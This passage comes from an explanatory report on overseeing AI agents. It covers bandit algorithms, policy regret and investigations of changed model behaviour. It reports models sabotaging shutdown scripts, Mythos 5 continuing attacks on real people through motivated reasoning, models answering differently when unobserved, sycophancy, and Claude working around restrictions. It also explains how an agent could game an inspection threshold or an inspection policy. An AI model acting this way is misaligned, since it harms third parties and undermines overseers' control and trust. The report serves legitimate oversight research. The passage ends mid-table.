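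Different models may also have learned to value different things, which breaks the assumption of shared rewards. If a model values the payout $r$ times as much, its exaggeration in the simple example becomes $r/(2\lambda)$. A model with $\lambda = 30$ and $r = 3$ therefore exaggerates as much as one with $\lambda = 10$ and $r = 1$. Overseers can still use the comparison to rank models by how much they exaggerate, but no longer by how reluctant they are to do it.

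The overseer needs some knowledge of the truth to find out whether the top-ranked system is exaggerating at all. Chang and colleagues describe a test that requires limits on the true rate, as well as the exact rates at which rewards and costs change, but they doubt that anyone could meet these requirements in practice. The limits alone are often enough. If an independent audit shows that at most 15% of the claims are complicated, the share that Version C labels complicated is at least three percentage points too high, whatever its costs and rewards. The audit doesn't show whether the excess comes from strategy or poor judgement.

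Changing the incentive provides evidence on that point. In the insurance example, doubling the payout would raise Plan 1's reported rate from 0.10 to 0.15. If exaggeration is proportional to the payout, as it is there, the overseer can infer that exaggeration accounted for 0.05 of the original report, so the true rate is 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 10. No amount of data at a single payout could have revealed this. For the claims agent, the overseer could vary the extra credit for complicated claims while keeping the claims the same. If the agent labelled more claims as complicated when the credit rose, poor judgement alone would be unlikely to explain the change. The agent might be exaggerating, or it might be looking harder for complications and finding real ones. An audit of the newly labelled claims could separate these explanations.

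If the labels don't change, the agent may be honest, or it may not know about the credit. The basic theory assumes that agents know the whole decision rule, but *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that they rarely do.

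## Can an overseer act safely without knowing which it faces?

An overseer who can't tell drift from manipulation still has to decide what to inspect next. Some bandit algorithms make that decision the same way whatever is causing the changes, and there are provable limits on how much these algorithms lose. But the proofs cover a particular kind of loss, which leaves out some of the harm a manipulative agent could do.

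### Weighting and randomising

Exp3, the algorithm that SAO falls back on after an alarm, can also run from the first round. It keeps a running estimate of each arm's total loss and chooses arms at random, favouring those with low estimates. Suppose the overseer of the insurance claims counts a loss of 1 for inspecting a claim that turns out to be fine and 0 for finding a failure. If $\tilde L_{t-1}(a)$ is the estimated total loss of queue $a$ so far, Exp3 inspects that queue in round $t$ with probability

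$$p_t(a) = \frac{e^{-\eta \tilde L_{t-1}(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{-\eta \tilde L_{t-1}(b)}},$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast the algorithm reacts. After each round, it divides the observed loss by the probability of the choice it made and adds the result to that queue's total. This is the same weighting that SAO uses for its second average.

With two queues and $\eta = 0.1$, each queue starts with a 50% chance of inspection. If the first inspection finds a household claim that is fine, the household total rises by 1/0.5, or 2, and the chance of inspecting that queue drops to 45%. A second fine household claim adds 1/0.45, or 2.22, and the chance drops to 40%. A claim that fails inspection adds nothing, so the chances don't change.

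Exp3's regret is at most $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$ for any sequence of outcomes, with $K$ arms and $T$ rounds (Okumura, 2025, *Robust Online Learning with Private Information*). For two queues and 10,000 rounds, that is 167 failures. The guarantee depends on randomness, because a deterministic learner can't achieve sublinear regret against an adaptive adversary, as *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) points out. An agent that could predict which queue the overseer would inspect next would keep that queue clean and put a failure in the other one. After 10,000 rounds the overseer would have found nothing, although one queue would have had at least 5,000 failures.

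EXP3++, which Seldin and Slivkins introduced in 2014, lowers Exp3's regret on stochastic rewards by adding a small extra probability of choosing each arm. The algorithm uses these extra choices to estimate how far each arm falls short of the best one, and makes fewer of them for arms that are clearly worse. The version in *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm* (2017) has stochastic regret of order $\sum_i (\log T)^2/\Delta_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the shortfall of arm $i$. Its adversarial regret bound is only twice that of Exp3.

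Tsallis-INF, the algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin that adapts without a test, needs no extra exploration. It replaces the exponential with an inverse square:

$$p_t(a) = \frac{4}{\eta_t^2\,\bigl(\tilde L_{t-1}(a) - x_t\bigr)^2}, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{4}{\sqrt t},$$

where $x_t$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If an arm is worse by $\Delta$ per round, its estimated total is about $\Delta t$ higher than the best arm's, and the formula gives it a probability of about $1/(4\Delta^2 t)$. Over $T$ rounds, these probabilities add up to about $\ln T/(4\Delta^2)$ visits. Each visit costs $\Delta$, so regret grows only as the logarithm of $T$. Against an adversary, regret stays of order $\sqrt{KT}$. Both rates are the best possible, apart from constant factors, for pseudo-regret, the measure that compares expected totals.

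Thompson Sampling, a popular method that picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, can do much worse when only the gaps between arms stay fixed. Zimmert and Seldin built such an environment, in which the method's regret was almost linear.

An overseer can have low regret and still know little about the queue it rarely inspects. With a gap of 0.3 between the two queues, and ignoring noise, Tsallis-INF would inspect about 17 household claims in 10,000 rounds. Those inspections are enough for it to keep choosing the better queue, but far too few to show what is happening in the household queue.

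### The cost of corrupted results

An environment can also be mostly stochastic with some tampering. Lykouris and colleagues introduced a measure of this tampering, the corruption level $C$, which takes the largest change to any arm's result in each round and sums these over all rounds. In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019), the adversary may react to the player's past choices, but not to the choice in the current round.

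The guarantees have improved quickly. The 2018 bound by Lykouris and colleagues multiplies $C$ by $K\log T/\Delta$. The 2019 paper's bound adds only $KC$ to the ordinary stochastic regret. In the Tsallis-INF bound, $C$ contributes a term of order $\sqrt{C\log T/\Delta}$ with two arms. None of these algorithms needs the value of $C$ in advance.

Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, tightened the last bound and worked out its constants. For two arms with a gap of 0.3 and a million rounds, their formulas give these limits:

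| Corruption level | Regret is at most about |
|---|---|
| 0 | 860 |
| 1,000 | 1,430 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2,900 |

These limits apply to regret measured on the results the player received, after corruption. If an agent disguises failures to pass inspection, the overseer cares about the real failures. Lykouris and colleagues similarly remark that corrupted rewards shouldn't count in applications such as spam. Corruption can change any arm's total by at most $C$, so counting real results can add up to $2C$ to the regret. With a corruption level of 1,000, the limit rises from 1,430 to 3,430.

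A better algorithm can't avoid a loss of this order. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) proves this with an adversary who makes two arms look identical for about $C$ rounds. Suppose the agent disguises every failure in both queues for 1,000 rounds. The overseer learns nothing about which queue is less productive, so whatever it does, there is a case in which that queue gets at least half of the inspections. If the gap is 0.3, the overseer then loses an average of at least 150 real failures.

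### A general method

Researchers used to redesign algorithms for each new kind of bandit problem to get good results in both environments. *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond* (Dann, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) describes a procedure that converts many existing algorithms that have only a worst-case guarantee into ones that do well in both.

The procedure works in epochs, each with one arm as the "candidate". The algorithm inside an epoch must have especially low regret if the candidate is the best arm, and ordinary worst-case regret otherwise. The procedure ends the epoch when the algorithm has played another arm at least half the time and the epoch is at least twice as long as the previous one. That arm becomes the next candidate.

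If the first epoch lasts 100 rounds, the second must last at least 200 and the third at least 400, so the candidate can change at most six times in 10,000 rounds. The rule for changing candidates depends only on the algorithm's own choices, not on a test of whether the rewards are stochastic. The algorithm can later replace a wrong candidate, whereas SAO's switch is permanent.

Few algorithms have the property that an epoch requires, so Dann and colleagues add a second procedure to create it. In each round, a master algorithm chooses between the candidate and an ordinary adversarial algorithm that handles all the other arms. The ordinary algorithm gets data only when the master chooses it, so its regret must rise only gradually as it gets less data. Dann and colleagues show that several standard algorithms meet this condition. The converted algorithms have logarithmic regret on stochastic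 rewards and regret of order $\sqrt T$ against an adversary, and corruption adds a term of order $\sqrt{C}$. The paper also covers problems where the best choice depends on the case at hand, which is closer to an overseer's job than choosing between two fixed queues.

### When the overseer has to name the worst queue

Playing safe can slow the overseer down more when it wants to identify one arm at the end. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that choosing arms uniformly at random is close to the best possible strategy against an oblivious adversary. But uniform sampling can be very slow when rewards are stochastic, because it tries clearly inferior arms as often as arms that are close to the best.

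Their compromise, called P1, ranks the arms by estimated total reward in every round. It is half as likely to choose the second arm as the top one, a third as likely to choose the third, and so on. If an overseer wants to find the queue with the most failures among 50, P1 gives the top-ranked queue 22% of inspections and the last one 0.44%, while uniform sampling would give each 2%. P1 never drops a queue, so an adversary can't gain much by making one look harmless early on. But P1's guarantee against an adversary requires about 6.4 times as many rounds as uniform sampling's.

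On stochastic rewards, uniform sampling is about as good as any method if all the other arms trail the best one by the same amount. If the gaps grow in proportion to rank, uniform sampling needs about 25 times as many rounds as the best stochastic method for 50 arms, but the lower bound does not rule out a robust method that avoids this. The fivefold penalty that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove for 50 arms arises when the gaps grow as the square root of rank. Ruling out the middling arms then takes a long time, and the estimates for the best arms stay noisy in the meantime.

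### What ordinary regret leaves out

The main objection to all these regret guarantees is that they hold outcomes fixed, even though an agent that reacts to inspections would have behaved differently under another inspection policy.

Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that exploits this by copying Exp3's calculations and setting each arm's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 will choose it. An agent could do something similar by taking more care over a queue when the overseer is more likely to inspect it. With two queues, Exp3's probabilities then settle at 50% each, and it loses about half a point per round, or 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Its ordinary regret is small because both queues look equally bad. Yet an overseer who had always inspected car claims would have lost very little, because the copied calculations would have moved towards household claims and the agent would have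 grown careless with car claims.

Policy regret, which Arora and colleagues proposed in 2012, measures this difference. If $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ is the reward in round $t$ after the choices $a_1$ to $a_t$,

$$\text{policy regret} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^T r_t(a,\dots,a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right].$$

The first sum is what the player would have earned by choosing $a$ from the start, including the adversary's reactions to that policy.

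No algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear against every adaptive adversary. The proof uses an adversary who permanently punishes one particular first move. With two queues, the player opens with one of them with a probability of at least one half, so an adversary who punishes that choice causes an expected loss of about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

Low ordinary regret can even require bad results. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, give an example in which the reward depends only on the current choice and the last two:

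| Last two choices | Reward for repeating the last choice | Reward for switching |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1/2 | 1 |
| Different | 0 | 0 |

A player who never switches earns 1/2 per round, the most that any policy can earn in the long run. But in every round a switch would have earned 1, so the player's ordinary regret is half a point per round. A player who alternates between two arms earns nothing, yet minimises ordinary regret at zero, because making two different choices leaves every option worthless.

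### Agents with short memories

The impossibility theorem relies on an adversary with unlimited memory. If the adversary's behaviour depends only on the player's current choice and the $m$ before it, Arora and colleagues can convert an ordinary algorithm into one with sublinear policy regret. The player picks an arm, stays with it for a batch of $\tau$ rounds, and gives the algorithm the batch's average result as if it came from a single round.

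Only the first $m$ rounds of each batch can still show reactions to the previous arm. If the original algorithm has regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, policy regret is at most

$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

Longer batches reduce the second term but leave the algorithm fewer chances to learn. Suppose an overseer with two queues knows that the agent's memory covers ten rounds. With the bound for Exp3 that Arora and colleagues use, the best batch length for a million rounds is about 345, and policy regret is at most about 87,000, or 0.087 per round. Over 100 million rounds, the bound falls to about 0.019 per round. The bound on total policy regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, compared with $T^{1/2}$ for ordinary regret, and later work proved that the $T^{2/3}$ rate can't be improved.

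*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) makes a similar assumption, that the adversary's response is a fixed function of the learner's last $m$ policies. An agent that loses its records after each short job might meet this condition, but one with access to years of inspection logs would not.

The outlook is more hopeful when the opponent is also learning. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues proved in 2018 that if both players in a repeated game use low-regret algorithms, such as Exp3, that respond only slightly to changes in a few recent moves, both also have low policy regret. An agent that plans its reactions needn't behave like this, and the theorem gives no protection against one that drops its standards all at once.

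### Exploring, exploiting and walking away

Learning can also give the opponent information. Okumura studies a learner with a private value, such as an advertiser that knows how much an ad slot is worth to it when the platform selling the slot doesn't. The platform may be stationary, drawing prices from a fixed distribution, or adaptive, using its knowledge of the learner's algorithm to set prices that earn it as much as possible.

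Suppose the slot is worth 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 to the advertiser. The platform charges 0.35 for a while and counts purchases. An algorithm with low ordinary regret must learn to buy if the value is 0.4 and to stay out otherwise. If the advertiser bought less than half the time, the platform tries 0.25, and then 0.15 if the same thing happens. This probing takes up a vanishing share of a long game, and from then on the platform can charge just under the true value. Okumura proves that every algorithm with sublinear ordinary regret can be exploited in this way and lose nearly all of its gains.

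Several algorithms designed only for stationary environments are also vulnerable. Some try every option for a while and then commit to one, so the platform can make an option look attractive during the trial and raise the price afterwards. UCB always picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, and the order in which it returns to the options reveals its value.

An overseer can have similar secrets, such as how much failure it will tolerate. An insurer might return to human staff only if an AI agent's failure rate exceeds 3.9%. If the agent benefits from cutting corners and finds this out, it can keep its failure rate just below the limit.

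Okumura's Explore-Exploit-Punish algorithm (EEP) guards against this in three phases:

1. *Explore.* The learner tries each option the same number of times, about $T^{2/3}(\ln T)^{1/3}$, and records the average payment and how often it got the slot.
2. *Exploit.* It stays with the option that did best and keeps new averages. After each round, it checks whether the new averages are consistent with the old ones.
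3. *Punish.* If they aren't, it stops taking part for the rest of the game.

The check uses confidence intervals, ranges that would almost certainly contain the true average in a stationary environment. After $s$ observations, the interval extends $\sqrt{2\ln T/s}$ to either side of the observed average. The learner leaves if the whole new interval for payments lies above the old one, or if the whole new interval for its success in getting the slot lies below its old one.

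In a game of a million rounds, the learner tries each option about 24,000 times, which gives a margin of 0.034. If the average payment was 0.20, the upper limit is 0.234. A platform that raises the price to 0.40 as soon as the second phase begins loses its customer after about 1,000 rounds. At 0.25 it loses the customer after about 107,000 rounds, and at 0.23 it never does. A platform that first behaves well for 500,000 rounds can then charge 0.40 for about 127,000 rounds, because the check uses the average since the phase began. Even then, the average overcharge for the phase is only about 0.04, and this limit shrinks as the game gets longer.

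EEP is "partially safe", meaning that no single strategy lets the platform take almost everything from every possible kind of learner. This is a weak guarantee, and a learner who never takes part also has it. If the four values in the example are equally likely, the platform's best fixed price is either 0.2 or 0.3. When the platform charges 0.3, an advertiser who uses EEP gains about 0.1 per round if their value is 0.4, and nothing if it is one of the other three.

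EEP also learns the best option in a stationary environment, where it rarely triggers the punishment phase by mistake. But Okumura's model has no category for benign drift. If rival bidders gradually pushed up the price, the learner would withdraw, just as it would from a manipulative platform. An overseer who used EEP would need an acceptable alternative to the agent, since an innocent change in the workload could lead to permanent withdrawal.

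### Analysing a random part of the data

When the overseer has a fixed set of records that someone may have altered, a different safeguard is to use a random subsample of them. An adaptive adversary sees the records before choosing which to change, while an oblivious one must choose how to distort their distribution before anyone draws the sample. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that random subsampling removes most of the adaptive adversary's advantage.

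Suppose an analysis needs $n$ records and works against an oblivious adversary. The overseer collects a larger set of $m$ records, picks $n$ of them at random, and analyses only those. If each record can take at most $d$ different values after tampering, then

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{n^4(\ln d)^2}{\varepsilon^4}\right)$$

is enough to make the analysis perform equally well against either adversary, to within a probability of $\varepsilon$.

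Blanc and Valiant give the example of a fair coin tossed repeatedly. An adversary who can change half of the tosses after seeing them can make them all heads or all tails, whichever takes fewer changes. No fixed oblivious strategy produces this pattern, in which all tosses agree but either side can come up, but an adversary can produce it by picking a side at random and then distorting the coin to match. They show that after subsampling, any adaptive tampering looks nearly the same as such a random choice among oblivious strategies. If the analysis withstands each of those strategies, it also withstands a random choice among them.

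The theorem is more useful as a principle than as a practical method. For $n = 100$, $d = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 480 billion records, before constant factors. Some polynomial increase in the number of records is unavoidable. For example, an analyst can estimate the size of a list of about a million equally likely items from the repeats in about a thousand random draws. If an adversary sees the draws and can delete a small share of them, it can remove the repeats, and the analyst then needs about a million draws. These figures leave out constants and logarithms.

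Subsampling also leaves the share of altered records about the same, so the analysis still has to withstand that much tampering. The theorem assumes that the original records are independent draws and that the adversary tampers with them once. It doesn't cover an agent that changes its later work in response to earlier inspections, so inspecting a random subset of that agent's claims doesn't make it equivalent to an oblivious adversary.

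### Harm that an average doesn't cover

Regret guarantees limit the total regret over many rounds, and they usually assume that no single loss exceeds 1. An overseer can meet this assumption by measuring every loss as a share of the worst possible one, but the guarantee may then be too loose to be useful. If the worst possible loss is a fraudulent payment of \$10 million by the claims agent, one unit of loss is \$10 million, and Exp3's limit of 167 units over 10,000 rounds is \$1.67 billion. If the overseer instead counts every failure equally, the \$10 million payment barely changes the regret.

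The guarantees for policy regret require that the effects of a mistake wear off. Arora and colleagues note that bounded memory has the same purpose as an assumption in earlier work by Ryabko and Hutter, who proved that a player can eventually learn to do well in environments that allow quick recovery from mistakes. An overseer can't recover quickly from leaking customer records or deleting a backup. Such mistakes resemble the first move in the impossibility proof, after which nothing the player does makes any difference.

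Withdrawal has the same limitation. EEP needs about 1,000 rounds to react to a doubled price, which is a small part of a million-round game, but an agent planning one irreversible action needs only one round. The overseer would have to check such an action before the agent carries it out, however good the agent's record is.

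## What have investigations of changed AI behaviour found?

Investigators studying a change in an AI system's behaviour can usually examine more than its outcomes. They may have the code, the logs and the previous version of the model, and they can often rerun a case with one thing changed. This has let them find the cause of some changes, but when investigating motive, they have mostly ruled out explanations.

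### Worse answers with ordinary causes

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. At first, the problem looked like normal variation in performance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving weaker answers at busy times.

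In its postmortem, Anthropic blamed three bugs in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another was a misconfiguration that corrupted the output, so an English answer might contain stray Thai or Chinese characters. The third was a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code into chip instructions, and it caused errors in how the model picked its next word.

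The postmortem, as quoted in Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), also states that Anthropic never lowers quality because of demand or server load. A company's denial is weak evidence about its own conduct. The bugs are stronger evidence, because each had a distinct mechanism and set of affected requests, and engineers could remove it and check the result. FAUN.dev lists a rollback of the misconfiguration on 2 September, rollbacks of the compiler fault on 4 and 12 September for different models, and routing fixes between 4 and 18 September. Because the repairs overlapped, simply comparing user complaints before and after any one date could not have separated the three causes. By 12 September, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), recorded that the company had identified the root causes and deployed a mitigation for each.

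An overall average can hide a cause such as the routing bug, which at first affected only 0.8% of requests to one model. Suppose a similar bug sends 0.8% of the insurance claims to the wrong server, where the agent fails on half of them. The overall failure rate rises from 2% to about 2.4%. By the formula for the shortest possible delay, the overseer needs about 13,000 inspections to notice the change, which would take six months. An overseer who recorded which server handled each claim, and inspected only claims from the faulty server, would need about four inspections.

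On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The withdrawal is good evidence that the update caused the sycophancy, because the users and their questions stayed much the same while the model changed back.

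OpenAI's rollback of its sycophantic update is poor evidence about which part of the update was to blame, because it reversed several changes at once. These included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the changes had together probably weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The rollback can't confirm this. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train several versions, each with one change left out.

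OpenAI's pre-release tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. A flattering model will do well in a test of whether people like it. Sycophancy raised the ratings OpenAI used to judge the model, much as manipulation would have, but training on those ratings is enough to explain the sycophancy. The case resembles that of the claims agent that grew sloppy because reviewers praised quick answers.

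### Changing one cause at a time

A bug leaves traces in code, but nobody can look up a model's motive in the same way. Researchers therefore work from predictions. They list the candidate causes, change one of them, hold everything else fixed, and rerun the case many times to see whether the behaviour follows. If $c$ is the candidate cause and $h$ is everything else, such as the model, the task and the history so far, its effect is

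$$\Pr(\text{behaviour} \mid c \text{ present},\, h) \;-\; \Pr(\text{behaviour} \mid c \text{ absent},\, h).$$

This is the logic of the overseer's coin toss, with one advantage. The overseer of a live system sees each week only once, whereas a researcher can return a model to the same moment and run both versions. The candidate explanations for a model that does something forbidden predict different results:

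| Explanation | Change that should stop the behaviour |
|---|---|
| The instructions were ambiguous | Clearer instructions |
| The model mistook a real target for a simulated one | Evidence that the target is real |
| The model puts finishing the task above other limits | A permitted way to finish, or no task left to finish |
| The model is protecting itself | No threat to the model |

In 2025, the research group Palisade reported that some models, while working through a series of maths problems, had disabled a script that was about to shut down their computer. News of this spread as evidence of self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment. The original instructions told the model to allow a shutdown but also to continue with the remaining problems, and its reasoning suggested that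 it treated the problems as the main task. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to say that a shutdown took priority over the problems, the resistance disappeared in Gemini and in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini.

The model faced the same threat under both sets of instructions. A self-preservation drive strong enough to override a clear order should have appeared under both, so the experiment is strong evidence against such a drive in this setting. It can't rule out a weaker preference for staying on, which a clear order would override.

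Palisade's follow-up paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), tested more models and more wordings. It found that some models still sabotaged the shutdown when explicitly told not to interfere, in some conditions up to 97% of the time. The rate depended on how clearly the instruction was worded and how strongly the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake. Models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user. Ambiguity therefore caused some of the resistance but can't explain all of it. A drive to finish the problems could explain the rest, though the outcomes alone don't rule out some concern for survival in the models that reacted to that framing.

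### The attack on a real project

On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). The agents it was testing were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player hacks into a mock network to find a hidden piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters.

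Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. In its notes, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. In early August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI did not yet know when the agent had realised its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test.

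If the attack was an honest mistake, evidence that the maintainer was real should have prevented it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this with replays. When a long task fills a model's working memory, the model condenses its progress into a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, replaced misleading words such as "personas", and added up to sixteen clarifications, including that the maintainers were outside the authorised scope and that the attack would affect real people. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the responses to its actions. In separate runs, they stopped and asked the model about the maintainer.

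With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope. Even with sixteen, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Because its conduct didn't change when its answers did, a simple lack of information can't explain the attacks.

Instructions had much more effect than information. When the researchers added a section to the summary ordering the model not to attack, attacks fell from 25 in 25 runs to 3 in 25. The lack of a clear prohibition may therefore have contributed to the incident. But the three remaining attacks are hard to explain by ambiguity, though the sample is too small to estimate their true rate precisely, which could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that such an order would normally come from the developer or the user, not from a model's own summary, so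 a model might give it more weight in ordinary use.

Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in these replays. Five other models continued it in runs where, if asked, they would have said that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

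### Arguments that all point one way

When asked whether the maintainer was simulated, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, taking it as a sign that the maintainer was invented. But human programmers use such assistants too. The file is about as likely to be there whether the maintainer is real or invented, so it is hardly evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of argument that they considered invalid, and every one they observed favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. If these had been random errors, some should have favoured the view that the maintainer was real.

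The model also became more confident in this view as its attack went on. To check whether it was learning something new, the researchers had another model, Opus 5, judge Mythos 5's observations from 25 runs without seeing its reasoning. The observations counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, counted neither way in six, and supported a link in only one.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching conclusions that let it continue its task. They suggest that training may have favoured models that reason this way because doing so helps them finish tasks, but they call their evidence for this indirect. They had no access to the details of the training, and much of what they analysed was text produced by Mythos 5 itself.

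Anthropic had already revised its explanation of a similar set of incidents. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during exercises in which they were wrongly told they had no internet access. At the time, it attributed the break-ins to an operational failure and to the models' belief that their targets were simulated. *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) withdraws that explanation and concedes that the company should not have drawn such strong conclusions about a model's beliefs from the model's own statements.

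In one of the experiments behind this reversal, researchers examined a run in which Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package. They showed other copies of the model each result it had received during the run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps during the run. The model could interpret the evidence correctly, but something about its situation during the run kept it from doing so.

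The researchers also returned the model to the moment just before it committed to publishing the package, and edited the latest result to look more real or more artificial. With the more realistic version, the share of runs in which the model noted that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. It stopped trying to publish by that route only when the output included an explicit statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish.

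This seems at odds with the AISI replays, where sixteen clarifications made no difference. The incidents differed, but the position of the evidence may also matter. Anthropic inserted a reminder that the model should deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but stopped in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. AISI's clarifications were scattered through a long summary, which may have weakened them in the same way.

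Anthropic's other two closely studied incidents had different explanations, although all three had looked alike from outside:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. A mistake about permission explains a good part of this case.
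- An internal research model attacked real systems, then worked out that they were real and stopped. That looked reassuring until the researchers replayed the run. In most of the replays the model carried on attacking, so the good ending may have been luck.

One small result bears on whether the model was reacting to its overseers. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might do real harm, it said they might in 13% of cases. When they described the question as a private note that no operator would read, it said so in 27%. The model's answers evidently depend on who it expects to read them. Anthropic thinks the model may hold back such concerns when communicating with people, but found no sign in the model's reasoning that it knew it was being misleading. Anthropic also found no attempt in any of the incidents to hide evidence, evade oversight or pursue a goal beyond the exercise.

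### Fewer attacks from newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the July attack was an isolated event. In each exercise, the model had run out of obvious ways to reach its target but could try a forbidden one through outside software projects. The researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

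| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

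GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 faced obstacles that a more capable successor might overcome. An overseer who saw only the scores would have no reason to treat the two models differently. Opus 4.8's score may be too low because most of its runs reached the limit of its working memory before finishing.

The drop from Mythos 5 to the later Anthropic models is hard to interpret. The later models may be better behaved, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, and may have behaved well for that reason. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment. GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for a different reason. It usually reasoned, correctly, that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it might have acted differently on a real network.

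### Getting past obstacles on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these actions much less serious than the hacking incidents and says they had minimal real-world impact.

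According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), Claude's tasks were unrelated to hacking and involved searching the web, analysing scientific data, filling in forms and collecting information. In most of the cases, Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, a pattern Anthropic calls persistence. An overseer who counted only finished tasks would have recorded these cases as successes. Similarly, if a new version of the claims agent started guessing what missing documents said instead of returning the claims, the office might at first notice only a shorter queue.

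Anthropic believes it might have avoided some of the failures if the tasks had specified the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. This is the ambiguity explanation again, which can't be tested from a collection of incidents that includes no runs with the clearer wording. A test would rerun the same tasks with the limits spelled out and count how often Claude still exceeded them. The hacking replays suggest that clearer limits would help a great deal but not solve the problem. Ordinary users will still write vague requests, and Anthropic says it also relies on further training and automatic filters.

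### Consistent errors and erratic ones

Repeated runs also show how much a model's errors vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this to ask whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They give a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

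Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out.

Suppose three agents each assess the same insurance claim four times, and the correct payment is \$1,000.

| Agent | Payments in four runs | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
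|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,020, 1,020, 1,020, 1,020 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
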